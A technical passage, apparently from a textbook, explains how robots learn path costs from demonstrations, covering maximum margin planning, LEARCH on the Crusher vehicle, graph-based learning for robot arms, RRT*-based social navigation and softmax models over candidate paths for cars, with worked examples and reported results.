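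## An off-road vehicle that learns from the planner's best path

A planner's lowest-cost path is a poor substitute for the expected features in the maximum entropy gradient. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, avoided this problem by using an objective whose descent direction depends only on the lowest-cost path. They were working on outdoor robots, where perception software measures the terrain in each cell of a map and a planner such as A* searches for the lowest-cost route across it. Engineers usually hand-tuned the function that converts the measurements into costs.

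### A margin over every other path

With $f_\zeta$ again standing for the summed features of a path $\zeta$, and weights $w$ that now measure cost instead of reward, the path costs $w \cdot f_\zeta$. The demonstration, with features $f_E$, should cost less than any other path between the same two points. Weights of zero would make all paths tie, so Ratliff and colleagues demand a margin $L(\zeta)$ that grows with the difference between the two paths:

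$$w \cdot f_E \le w \cdot f_\zeta - L(\zeta) \quad \text{for every other path } \zeta.$$

The simplest loss $L$ counts the cells on $\zeta$ that the demonstrator did not visit. A smoothed count, which penalises paths less when they are close to the demonstrated one, worked somewhat better.

There are far too many paths to check, but if the inequality holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. Since the loss is a sum over cells, one can find that path by subtracting each cell's loss from its cost and running an ordinary planner on the altered map, a step known as loss-augmented planning. The subtraction lowers the cost of paths that stray from the demonstration, so in training the demonstration has to beat them by a margin.

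Often no weights satisfy every inequality, so the method minimises the violation, averaged over the demonstrations:

$$R(w) = w \cdot f_E - \min_\zeta \left[ w \cdot f_\zeta - L(\zeta) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, scaling up all the weights could turn the slightest advantage into any margin required. $R$ is convex, so it has no lesser minima to get stuck in, but it has a kink wherever the cheapest path changes. At a kink one can use the slope of any piece that meets there, which is a subgradient. If $f_*$ denotes the features of the loss-augmented path, the update with step size $\alpha$ is

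$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(f_E - f_* + \lambda w).$$

Each step lowers a feature's weight in the cost function if the demonstration has more of that feature than the planned path, and raises it if the demonstration has less. A* needs positive costs, so a projection after each step moves the weights back if any cell's cost has fallen too low. The weights converge to the minimum if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

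The first two terms of $R$ together are at least the loss of the path $\hat\zeta$ that the planner would choose without the discount. This is because the minimum is at most $w \cdot f_{\hat\zeta} - L(\hat\zeta)$, and the demonstration's cost is at least $w \cdot f_{\hat\zeta}$, so subtracting the minimum from that cost leaves at least $L(\hat\zeta)$. Lowering $R$ therefore limits how far the planned path can stray from the demonstrated one. This holds even if the driver was not minimising any cost, but it does not show whether the weights match the driver's preferences.

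### Two paths by hand

Suppose a driver takes a path of length 10 and roughness 1, and the planner returns one of length 8 and roughness 3. With weights of 1 on length and 0.5 on roughness, the driver's path has a cost of $10 + 0.5 = 10.5$ and the planner's has a cost of $8 + 1.5 = 9.5$. The difference in features is $(10, 1) - (8, 3) = (2, -2)$. If we ignore the margin and the $\lambda$ term, a step of size 0.25 lowers the weight on length to 0.5 and raises the weight on roughness to 1.0. The driver's path now has a cost of $5 + 1 = 6$ and the planner's has a cost of $4 + 3 = 7$.

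If the planner's path has a loss of 2, a lead of 1 isn't enough. Loss-augmented planning lowers that path's cost to $7 - 2 = 5$ and still selects it. Another step, half as large, gives weights of 0.25 and 1.25 and path costs of 3.75 and 5.75, a difference of 2 that exactly meets the margin. On a real map, some third path might now have the lowest cost.

The demonstration ranks above this one alternative whenever roughness has a larger weight than length. This comparison doesn't determine how much larger, so that depends on the margin and the preference for small weights.

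The same thing happens with the three commuter routes of length 4, 5 and 6. Say that 80% of trips take the shortest route and 20% the middle one, and that any route other than the driver's has a loss of 1. Below a cost of 1 per unit of length, the shortest trips violate the margin and raise the cost more strongly than the middle trips lower it. Above 1, only the middle trips affect the cost, and they lower it. So the cost settles at 1, and it would also settle there if 40% of trips took the middle route. At 60% it would fall to zero. A maximum entropy weight changes smoothly with the demonstrator's consistency, whereas this one stays at the value set by the margin until the majority of trips take a different route.

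### Roads, trees and a nonlinear cost

In the first tests, Ratliff and colleagues drew a single path on a satellite image and planned in a different part of the map. Costs learned from a path along a road kept A* on roads, and costs learned from a path through woodland kept it under the trees. On a second map, made from a helicopter's laser scans, they also trained a classifier to predict the next cell from local features and the direction of the goal. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. Even at 85% accuracy, only about 4% of 20-step stretches would be error-free if errors were independent.

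A weighted sum of features can't express that tall vegetation is harmless when sparse but dangerous when dense, unless an engineer supplies a feature for the combination. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to nonlinear costs, but its algorithm ran the linear one inside its own loop to keep costs positive, which made it slow to converge. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes a simpler replacement called LEARCH.

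Each round of LEARCH begins with loss-augmented planning. The algorithm then builds a small data set from the two paths, in which the feature vectors on the planned path have the target +1, for "raise the cost here", and those on the demonstrated path have −1. Where the paths share a cell, the targets cancel. An off-the-shelf regression method fits a function $h$ to these targets, which extends the corrections to similar terrain elsewhere, and the cost function $c$ changes to

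$$c(f) \leftarrow c(f)\, e^{\eta h(f)},$$

where $f$ is now the feature vector of one cell and $\eta$ is the step size. The exponential keeps every cost positive without a projection. It also lets costs spread over a wide range quickly. With $\eta = 0.5$, terrain that gets a correction of +1 ten times in a row ends up about 150 times as expensive as it started. This suits driving, where most ground is acceptable and a few things are disastrous.

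### Demonstrations that no costs can explain

Suppose a driver crossing a uniform meadow passes a large tree on the left, and the planner chooses an equally good path on the right. The features of the two paths are equal, so the update is zero, which is harmless even though the margin can never be met. The updates do harm when the left path is slightly longer. If the driver crosses 105 cells of grass and the planner 100, every update lowers the cost of grass, because the two paths would have equal costs only if that cost were zero. Costs must stay positive, so the learner never reaches zero, and in the meantime it undoes what it learned from drivers who went out of their way to avoid grass.

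In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) found that people often take slightly longer routes than necessary, and they tried three remedies. The first gives the planned and the demonstrated path equal total weight in the regression. In the meadow, this divides the 105 cells by 105 and the 100 by 100, so the corrections to the cost of grass cancel. Silver and colleagues prove that the balanced corrections never point against the original ones. Balancing made little difference on paths that a planner had generated from a known cost, as expected, since one cost function explains all of them. It did significantly better on held-out examples when people had drawn the paths.

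To handle small errors in a demonstration, such as driving a little too close to a tree, Silver and colleagues treat the demonstration as a corridor. In each round, the planner finds the lowest-cost path inside the corridor, and this path replaces the recorded one. In one example, the learned cost of trees tripled. Narrow corridors improved the match on held-out paths, while wide ones smoothed away what the driver was showing. The objective is no longer convex, but they saw no problems from this when they trained on several demonstrations. A corridor narrower than a tree can't move the path to the other side of it, so corridors don't replace balancing.

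The third remedy deals with drivers who change their minds, such as one who heads into what turns out to be a dead end and backs out. In the recording, the whole detour looks intended. Silver and colleagues fit a deliberately flexible cost function to each drive and discard the parts that even this function fits unusually badly. Removing about 10% of one drive slightly improved the results on other drives.

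### Crusher in the field

Silver and colleagues used LEARCH on Crusher, an unmanned vehicle built for steep slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Satellite or aircraft images and aerial laser scans provided a fixed costmap of the whole site before the drive, and onboard cameras and laser scanners updated the costs nearby as the vehicle moved. Field D*, a grid planner, planned the route to the goal. It interpolates between cells, so its paths are not limited to eight headings. A local planner chose among short motions the vehicle could make.

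Hand-tuning an overhead map meant classifying the imagery into terrain types and assigning a cost to each. On a site of about 60 square kilometres, paths planned with the learned map had a 23% lower loss than those planned with the hand-tuned map, measured against routes drawn by a team member who had not worked on overhead costs. On a 2-square-kilometre site, drawing the demonstrations took 12 minutes, while classifying and tuning took an hour. The loss was 0.43 for the learned map and 0.56 for the hand-tuned one, where 0 is a perfect match. Given only the terrain classes, LEARCH had a loss of 0.52, so most of the gain came from the full data rather than from better tuning.

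Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres with learned overhead maps in tests that the sponsor monitored. Silver and colleagues also ran two courses of about 6 kilometres with each kind of map. The learned map led to slightly longer routes, but the total terrain cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other, and the vehicle drove a little faster. They calculated terrain cost with the vehicle's onboard cost function, which engineers had tuned by hand, so the measure didn't favour the learned map. The vehicle drove each course only once per map.

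The onboard costs were a harder test, because engineers had been refining them for more than three years. Version records show 145 changes to the cost function's structure and over 300 to its parameters. The training data for LEARCH was about 3 kilometres of remote-controlled driving, which took a few hours to collect. Each moment of a drive served as a separate example of what to plan given the sensor data so far. Because the team had logged the raw data, they could change the features and retrain without driving again.

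The researchers compared four cost functions over more than 150 kilometres, with 295 legs between waypoints for each. One was designed by the engineers, and the other three were learned. Of those, one used Field D* as the planner during learning, and two used the local planner that would steer the vehicle. The local planner often can't reproduce a human manoeuvre in one planning cycle, so before learning the last cost function, the researchers replaced each demonstrated manoeuvre with a similar one that the planner could make.

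| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Changes between forward and reverse per metre | Safety stops per leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with Field D* | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

The costs learned with Field D* doubled the rate of safety stops. Field D* ignores the vehicle's limits on turning, so a moderate cost is enough to steer its path around an obstacle. The local planner has to make a wide swerve, and the same cost is too low to make the swerve worthwhile.

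The last version drove faster than the hand-tuned one and reversed less, and the difference in safety stops was not significant. But the rates amount to about nine stops against eight, too few to show that the two were equally safe. The saving in engineering time is much clearer than the improvement in driving.

### Subgradients on a partly seen map

Crusher's regressors used features that engineers had designed. Later researchers trained neural networks to produce the costs, for example on an all-terrain vehicle that learns from sampled rollouts. Others adapted maximum margin planning to RRT* for a social robot. Wulfmeier and colleagues combined a network with the maximum entropy gradient, which requires values for every cell of the map. Computing them all is wasteful when the robot has seen only a small part of the map.

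Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments*, again used the planner's paths to learn costs. Their model turns laser scans into the probability that each cell is occupied, and a network turns those probabilities into costs. A* searches backwards from the goal to find $Q(u)$, the lowest cost of any path to the goal that begins with move $u$. The probability $\pi(u)$ of each move is proportional to $e^{-Q(u)}$, and training raises the probability of the demonstrated moves.

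The derivative of $Q(u)$ with respect to the cost of any step on the map is the number of times the best path uses that step. If $\mu_u$ lists these counts and the demonstrator chose $u_E$, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the step costs is

$$\mu_{u_E} - \sum_u \pi(u)\,\mu_u.$$

This update has the same form as the maximum margin update, except that it replaces the single planned path with a weighted average of one path per available move. A slightly longer detour is then treated as less likely, rather than as a violation that no choice of costs can fix. However, the method has the flaw that Ziebart and colleagues found in action-based models, which divide probability among the moves at each junction rather than among whole routes.

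A* evaluates only the cells it reaches. On simulated maps of 100 by 100 cells, Wang and colleagues' planner took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 14 for value iteration over the whole map. Their robot reached the goal in 90.1% of new maps, compared with 31.1% for one trained with Wulfmeier and colleagues' method. The subgradient probably explains little of that gap, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the explicit map their model also builds from successive scans. A version that learned only how to read the sensor, with costs fixed at 1 for free cells and 100 for obstacles, reached the goal every time, though its paths matched the shortest ones less closely. The demonstrations came from A* on the true map, so the tests did not cover inconsistent human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also suggest RRT as the planner but did not test it, and the derivative is exact only if the planner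 has found the best path for each move.

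## An arm and a social robot that search graphs and trees

Crusher's planner searched a grid over the ground, which has only two dimensions. For an arm with seven joints, a grid fine enough to be useful is far too large. *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, 2015) instead builds a graph by scattering points through the arm's configuration space and connecting neighbouring points, then runs maximum entropy IRL exactly on that graph. The paper argues that when people dislike a planned motion, the cause is usually a coarse choice, such as the side from which the hand approaches a cup. A sparse graph can represent such choices, and a trajectory optimiser can smooth the path afterwards.

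### A graph of arm poses

The graph has 210,000 nodes. An even grid of that size over the arm's seven joints would have fewer than six values per joint, so Byravan and colleagues concentrated the nodes where they expected the arm to go. They drew a straight line in joint space from the start pose to the goal, placed 21 waypoints on it, and sampled poses from a Gaussian around each waypoint. The Gaussians are wide in the middle of the line and narrow near its ends, where demonstrations stay close to the line, and the wide ones contribute more samples. Each pose connects to its 15 nearest neighbours. The procedure doesn't use the demonstrations, because the robot won't have any for a new task.

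A demonstration passes between the nodes, so the method replaces it with a nearby path on the graph. A modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm favours, at each node $V_p$, the neighbour $V_j$ with the smallest value of

$$\gamma\,\|V_j - V_p\|^2 + \min_{k \ge p} \|V_j - \xi_k\|^2,$$

where the $\xi_k$ are the demonstrated poses that still lie ahead and $\gamma$ is a weight, not a discount factor. The first term keeps the steps short and the second keeps the path close to the demonstration. This projection also reduces the length mismatch that arises on grids. The demonstration and its alternatives are now all graph paths with similar zigzags, so the extra length largely cancels when the learner compares them.

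On the graph, the partition function is a sum again. If $c(v) = \theta \cdot f(v)$ is the cost of node $v$ and $N(v)$ its set of neighbours, the summed weight of all ways to finish from $v$ is

$$Z(v) = e^{-c(v)} \sum_{v' \in N(v)} Z(v'), \qquad Z(\text{goal}) = 1.$$

This is the commuter's backward pass, except that the arm can cross each edge in both directions, so the sum includes paths with loops. The sum stays finite if the cost of each step is high enough to offset the number of branches. With exactly 15 neighbours per node, any cost per step above $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$ is enough. Byravan and colleagues solve for the values by repeated sweeps and compute the expected features for the gradient without approximating them by those of a single best path.

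They used about 100 yes-or-no features. Many are the bins of a histogram, such as whether the distance to the nearest obstacle falls in a certain range. Because each bin has its own weight, the cost can change with distance in any shape, although it is still a weighted sum. Other features describe the tilt of the hand, the height of the elbow, and whether the hand is above a laptop. A constant feature, equal to 1 at every node, makes the expected path length match the demonstrations as well.

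To turn a graph path into a motion, the optimiser interpolates it and adjusts the poses $\xi_i$ by gradient descent on

$$U(\xi) = \eta\, U_{\text{smooth}}(\xi) + \sum_i \theta \cdot f(\xi_i),$$

where $U_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises acceleration. Yes-or-no features have no useful derivative, so the optimiser estimates the slope by shifting the poses slightly and recomputing the cost. It starts from the lowest-cost graph path and from 25 paths sampled from the learned distribution, and keeps the result with the lowest total cost. Byravan and colleagues set the smoothness weight $\eta$ by hand, to 10 for constrained motions and 4 for larger ones, so the final motion depends partly on a cost that the learner did not infer.

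### Carrying a cup past a laptop

The tests used a Barrett WAM arm and an arm of the PR2, a two-armed research robot. The arm had to approach an object from a given side, carry a can upright, or carry a cup of water upright without passing over electronic devices. Four people guided the arm by hand to provide about 50 demonstrations per task, of which 70% served for training. For the cup task, the held-out scenes gave these results:

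| Source of the trajectory | Points in collision (%) | Average tilt (degrees) | Points above electronics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| CHOMP, avoiding obstacles only | 12.9 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Lowest-cost graph path, not optimised | 12.8 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Optimised from random paths | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Optimised from the lowest-cost graph path | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
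| Optimised from sampled graph paths | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

CHOMP is a trajectory optimiser with no information about cups or laptops, so comparing against it shows only that the task requires more than avoiding obstacles. The comparison with random starting paths is more informative. These paths ignore the graph, yet optimising them with the learned cost gives results nearly as good as starting from paths sampled from the graph. The graph therefore mattered mainly for learning. Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn the cost with the local optimiser alone, by matching the features of its output to those of the demonstrations. The weights did not converge with one starting path, with many, or when learning started from the graph-based weights.

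The scores in the table are for planned trajectories on recorded scenes. Byravan and colleagues include a video of the PR2 in operation but give no success rate for executed motions. In the human's trajectories, 2.7% of points are in collision, probably because the geometric model approximates the robot by spheres and the objects by boxes.

Byravan, Montfort and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method in simulation in *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*. They counted a can-carrying motion as a success only if it avoided collisions and its largest tilt was smaller than the demonstrator's. The method succeeded in 66% of held-out scenes, compared with about 90% for approaching an object from a given side. They suspected that the sparse graph could not represent the small changes in pitch and roll that people make to keep a can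 level. Few nodes, if any, hold the can exactly upright, and projecting a demonstration onto the graph loses part of it before learning starts. Smoothing the paths recovered some of the loss, raising the success rate from 45% to 66%.

The nodes also contain only joint angles, not speed, so the learned cost can't represent a preference for slowing down near a person. Every new start and goal requires a new graph, and the number of nodes needed for a given resolution still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

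### A tree in place of the decision process

Building and solving a new graph for every scene is slow for a robot that moves among people. Many such robots already use RRT*, which grows a tree of collision-free paths through continuous space. In *Teaching Robot Navigation Behaviors to Optimal RRT Planners*, Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino (2017) use this planner in maximum entropy IRL, and call the method RTIRL (rapidly-exploring random trees inverse reinforcement learning). They used a telepresence robot, which a remote user steers through a building, so ordinary use could supply demonstrations.

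They describe each position of the robot with five features:

- the distance to the goal;
- closeness to the nearest obstacle, which is 1 at contact, 0.5 at 20 centimetres and 0.17 at a metre;
- closeness to the front of a person, a Gaussian with a width of 1.2 metres in the direction the person faces and 0.8 metres sideways;
- closeness to a person's back, a round Gaussian with a width of 0.8 metres;
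- closeness to a person's right side, a narrower Gaussian meant for corridors where people keep to the right.

With several people in the scene, each of the last three takes its highest value over all of them. The feature total of a path $\zeta$ with points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ accumulates with the distance travelled,

$$f(\zeta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \frac{f(x_i) + f(x_{i+1})}{2}\,\|x_{i+1} - x_i\|,$$

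and the path's cost is $\omega \cdot f(\zeta)$.

In each round, RTIRL runs RRT* several times in every training scene with the current weights. It averages the feature totals over runs and scenes to get $\bar f_{\text{RRT*}}$, subtracts the demonstrations' average $\bar f_D$, and updates

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\left(\bar f_{\text{RRT*}} - \bar f_D\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the step size and $\phi$ grows from round to round, so the steps shrink. (The published formula has a minus sign in place of the plus, presumably a misprint, since according to the accompanying text a weight should rise when the planned paths have too much of its feature.)

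The average over runs differs from the expectation in the maximum entropy model. Multiplying all the weights by ten would make the maximum entropy distribution much narrower, but RRT* only compares costs, so it would build the same tree from the same random samples. The planned paths vary because the tree grows at random and stops early, so their variation doesn't depend on how consistent the demonstrator was. RTIRL also rescales the weights to add up to 1, so it doesn't learn their overall scale. In effect, it looks for weights under which a nearly optimal planner matches the demonstrated features.

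*Rapidly Exploring Learning Trees*, by Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, instead extends maximum margin planning to RRT*. The method, RLT*, uses RRT* rather than A* for loss-augmented planning, which discounts paths that stray from the demonstration. Shiarlis and colleagues also ran the learned behaviour on a real telepresence robot.

### Two algorithms with the same features

Pérez-Higueras and colleagues first compared the methods on demonstrations whose true weights were known. To make the demonstrations, they fixed a set of weights and let RRT* plan a path for ten seconds in each of 30 scenes with one to three people. They trained each method on 20 scenes and tested it on the other 10, using three different splits. The relative error in the weights averaged 0.068 for RTIRL, 0.171 for RLT* and 0.482 for the original maximum margin method with A* on a grid. Under the true cost function, RTIRL's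 paths differed in cost from the demonstrations by 13% on average, compared with 30% for RLT* and 33% for the grid-based method.

The set-up helps RTIRL because RRT* produced the demonstrations and RTIRL matches the average output of RRT*. The original description of RLT* did not specify its loss function exactly, so Pérez-Higueras and colleagues wrote their own, which measures the distance to the demonstrated path, capped at one metre. A different loss might have given RLT* better results.

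The gap between RTIRL and RLT disappeared on human demonstrations. Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino (2018), in *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks*, recorded 300 paths on which an expert steered a robot around people who stood still. They trained on 250 paths and tested on 50, again in three splits. They measured the distance from each point on the planned path to the nearest point on the demonstrated one, did the same in the other direction, and averaged the two results. The two methods scored about the same on this measure and on the difference in feature totals. Their errors may come mainly from what they share, a weighted sum of the same five features. Inconsistent driving could also hide a difference of the size seen in the synthetic test.

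The same comparison included a neural network that took a map of obstacles and people and directly predicted the path as an image. RRT* used the prediction as its costmap and drew 70% of its samples from the predicted area. The network did not use the five features or infer preferences over them, yet the resulting paths were equally close to the demonstrated ones. A close match to the demonstrated paths is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

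For the trials on the telepresence robot, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues trained RTIRL on demonstrations from their laboratory and from a care home in Troyes, France. The robot replanned every half second with the learned cost in a room of 4.6 by 7.6 metres. They compared it with a standard navigation program that treats people as obstacles. Each program ran four times for each arrangement of people. When two people stood talking, the learned system went around them without interrupting. When the two people were not interacting, most measures differed little between the two programs.

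None of the five features describes a group. The likely explanation is that when two people face each other, the Gaussians in front of them fill the gap between them and penalize paths through it. That effect comes largely from the design of the features. Measuring what learning the weights added would require comparing the robot with one that uses the same features but hand-set weights.

### When the tree stops early

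A learner that plans thousands of times can't give RRT* long enough to get close to the best path every time. With 20 scenes, five runs of three seconds each and 100 rounds, RTIRL already spends more than eight hours planning if it runs one plan at a time. Let $f^*$ be the average features of the best paths under the current weights. The difference that drives the update then splits into two parts:

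$$\bar f_{\text{RRT*}} - \bar f_D = \left(\bar f_{\text{RRT*}} - f^*\right) + \left(f^* - \bar f_D\right).$$

Only the second bracket contains information about the reward. Repeating the plan removes the random scatter from the first bracket but not its average, which is the planner bias. More rounds of learning can't remove this bias either.

With RTIRL's features, this error has a predictable direction. Suppose the weights are already right and the demonstrated path is the best one, with feature totals of 5 for distance to the goal and 1 for closeness to people. A tree that stops early returns a path that wobbles around the same route and is 6% longer. The features accumulate with distance travelled, so the totals rise by 0.3 and 0.06, to about 5.3 and 1.06. The update therefore raises the goal weight by five times as much as the weight on closeness to people. If the two weights were equal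 before, the goal weight is now larger, and the robot's next path will run straighter and pass people more closely.

Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested how sensitive the two tree-based learners are to planning time, using the synthetic demonstrations:

| Planning during learning | Error in weights, RTIRL | Error in weights, RLT* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of 0.5 seconds | 0.098 | 0.149 |
| Five runs of 3 seconds | 0.068 | 0.171 |
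| One run of 9 seconds | 0.077 | 0.180 |

They conclude that repetition makes short planning times workable. The results are consistent with that, but planning time and repetitions changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. The test also understates the problem for human data, because its demonstrations came from RRT* too and contained some of the same planner error, which partly cancels in the difference. Paths steered by a person don't have the wobble of a random tree, so that error wouldn't cancel in the same way.

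RLT* faces the same difficulty, since the maximum margin update is a valid subgradient only if the planner has found the lowest-cost path after the discount. Shiarlis and colleagues cache parts of the computation, which makes planning much faster and leaves time for a more thorough search. The margin objective also makes some failures easy to detect. The demonstration is itself a path between the two points and gets no discount, so the true minimum can't exceed its cost. If the tree returns a path that costs more than the demonstration even after the discount, the search has failed, and the learner can skip the update. A similar check works for RTIRL, without the discount. In the example with the wobbling path, equal weights of 0.5 give the demonstration a cost of 3.0 and the planned path 3.18, which can only be planner error. The check doesn't detect a search that finds a path with a lower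 cost than the demonstration but misses a still better one.

Byravan and colleagues' method for the arm avoids search error during learning because it sums exactly over the paths in the graph. The graph's coarseness introduces error instead, and projecting the demonstrations onto the graph makes them equally coarse. The local optimiser reintroduces search error, but it runs only after the weights are fixed.

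### Sampling the paths of pedestrians

Another way to avoid a best-path planner is to sample trajectories in proportion to their probability. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) did this for pedestrians. According to *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021), they learned a joint distribution over the trajectories of everyone in the scene, including the robot. They represented each trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve described by a limited number of parameters. They sampled these curves with Hamiltonian Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes random changes to the curves, using the slope of the cost to favor likely ones. It accepts or rejects each proposal so that the samples follow the maximum entropy distribution in the long run.

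Such a sampler has trouble moving from paths on one side of a person to paths on the other, because the paths in between run through the person and are very improbable. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore treated each homotopy class separately and made the final distribution a mixture over the classes. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can deform smoothly into the other without crossing an obstacle, so paths that pass a person on the left are in a different class from paths that pass on the right.

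These samples spread out according to the cost, unlike RTIRL's repeated plans, so the size of the weights reflects how consistent the pedestrians were. The estimate still has errors if the sampler runs too briefly or leaves out a likely class. The method also needs a lot of computation, because if every pair of people can pass on either side, five people have up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations and 24 people have about $10^{83}$. It uses heuristics to select certain classes, and Baghi and Dudek judge that it does not scale to a few dozen people. The group's data came from scenes with three to five pedestrians, and they tried the approach on a real robot in an overtaking scenario.

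### Networks and a few demonstrations

Later work on RRT* has mostly replaced the weighted sum. In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning Based on Generative Adversarial Network*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2024) introduced GAN-RRT*, which keeps the five features of RTIRL but passes them through a neural network with ten hidden units. This network, the generator, outputs the cost of a tree node. A second network, the discriminator, receives the features and the cost and learns to distinguish nodes on planned paths from nodes on demonstrated ones. The generator is trained to make the discriminator misclassify them.

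Comparing nodes instead of whole paths may reduce the planner error, because a wobble in a path adds to its feature totals but hardly changes the features at any one point. However, a demonstrated path only shows where the robot went, so it gives indirect evidence about the cost of each point.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues trained on 75 static maps and tested on 25. GAN-RRT* chose the same homotopy class as the demonstrator in 94% of cases, compared with 90% for an earlier version with a single network and 75% for plain RRT*. The gain of four percentage points over the single network is equivalent to about one of the 25 test maps.

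The planner also ran on a real robot in small scenes with three pedestrians. Twenty participants rated its paths at 4.18 out of 5 on average, against 3.6 for the single network and 3.36 for plain RRT*. In another test, participants watched three runs and picked the one they thought a person had steered. The reported rate of mistaking GAN-RRT* for the person was 81%. If this is a share of all choices, at most 19% went to the real demonstration, so participants were probably picking the most considerate path instead of recognising a human driver.

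Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid instead of a tree, with 60 by 60 cells covering an area of 6 by 6 metres. They wanted a robot to let a person through a narrow doorway, which requires waiting as well as steering, so "stay" is one of the five actions. A network computes a reward for every cell from an overhead image, the recent movements of the robot and the person, and the robot's goal. Because they had only 15 demonstrations, they generated extra training paths from random starting points near the robot and penalised abrupt differences between the rewards of neighbouring cells.

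All the experiments were in simulation. The robot succeeded about 92% of the time across 13 new combinations of start and goal, with five runs each, compared with 82% without the smoothing penalty. A hand-written rule that makes the robot back off after a deadlock also reached about 82%, but took roughly 30 seconds longer when the two met in the doorway. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance controller, succeeded in only three of the 13 combinations.

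The grid is small enough for the learner to solve the forward problem without a random tree. But the robot moves only along the grid's two axes, so a diagonal route is 41% too long. ORCA, which was not part of the learning, chooses the actual velocities using the planned route as a reference. All the test episodes used the same doorway as the demonstrations.

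## A car on city streets that scores a fixed set of candidate paths

A car in traffic needs less search than an arm or a robot in a crowded room, because the lane fixes most of its path and the main decision is how fast to drive. A planner can therefore generate a hundred or so reasonable motions, and the learner can treat them as the only ones available. This replaces the integral over all trajectories with a short sum, much as Ziebart and colleagues normalised over a fixed class of reasonable taxi routes.

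### A softmax over candidates

Suppose a planner proposes $K$ candidates $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ for the current scene, and a reward function $r_\theta$ gives each one a score. The maximum entropy model then becomes

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

This is the softmax, the same formula that image classifiers use to choose among labels. If the driver chose candidate $\tau^*$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

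$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau^*) = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau^*) - \sum_{j} P(\tau_j)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau_j).$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is again the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. If the candidates don't depend on the reward, the planner runs once per scene instead of once per gradient step.

Researchers had applied this approximation to cars before anyone used it to drive one in a city. *Driving with Style* (2019) summed over the behaviours that a general-purpose planner explores in one planning cycle. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) used a limited number of feasible trajectories. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) generated the samples with a motion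 planner that accounts for other drivers. Its method predicted recorded human driving more accurately than two other IRL methods.

The sum over candidates approximates the integral only if the candidates cover the space evenly. If the planner generates them with density $q(\tau)$, the model's probabilities are in effect proportional to $q(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}$, so $q$ acts as the density of the reference measure $\lambda$. Importance weights can correct for this when $q$ is known.

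### Near-copies of one path

Suppose a driver approaching a queue brakes gently in 60% of recordings and hard in 40%. The only feature is 1 for hard braking and 0 for gentle braking. With one candidate path of each kind, the fitted weight is $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, a mild penalty on hard braking.

Now the planner adds two near-copies of the gentle candidate. At the old weight, the probability of hard braking falls from 0.40 to $0.667/3.667 = 0.18$. The gradient is $0.40 - 0.18 = +0.22$, so the learner raises the weight until $e^\theta/(3 + e^\theta) = 0.4$, at $\theta = +0.69$. The driver still brakes hard 40% of the time, but hard braking now has a higher learned reward than gentle braking. A car that always executes the highest-scoring candidate will therefore brake hard every time. Adding two copies of the hard candidate instead would have given a weight of −1.50.

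Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people's choices shift in the way the softmax predicts. Participants in an online study picked a route around an obstacle on a small grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more equally good routes on the right, and 41% went left, compared with the 23% the softmax predicts. The second group had only 37 people, but that was enough to reject the softmax prediction at the 5% level.

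Their remedy divides each candidate's weight by the number of candidates that resemble it:

$$P(\tau_i) \propto \frac{e^{r(\tau_i)}}{\sum_j s(\tau_i, \tau_j)},$$

where the similarity $s$ is a Gaussian function of the distance between the two candidates' features. In the braking example, each gentle candidate counts for a third, and the weight returns to −0.41. This goes further than importance weighting, which would only recover the maximum entropy integral. That integral itself gives more probability to a broad family of similar paths than to a single narrow one, and Bobu and colleagues argue that people don't choose that way. The result depends on which features define similarity and on the width of the Gaussian, which they fit automatically to the candidates.

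### Proposals, a filter and a scorer

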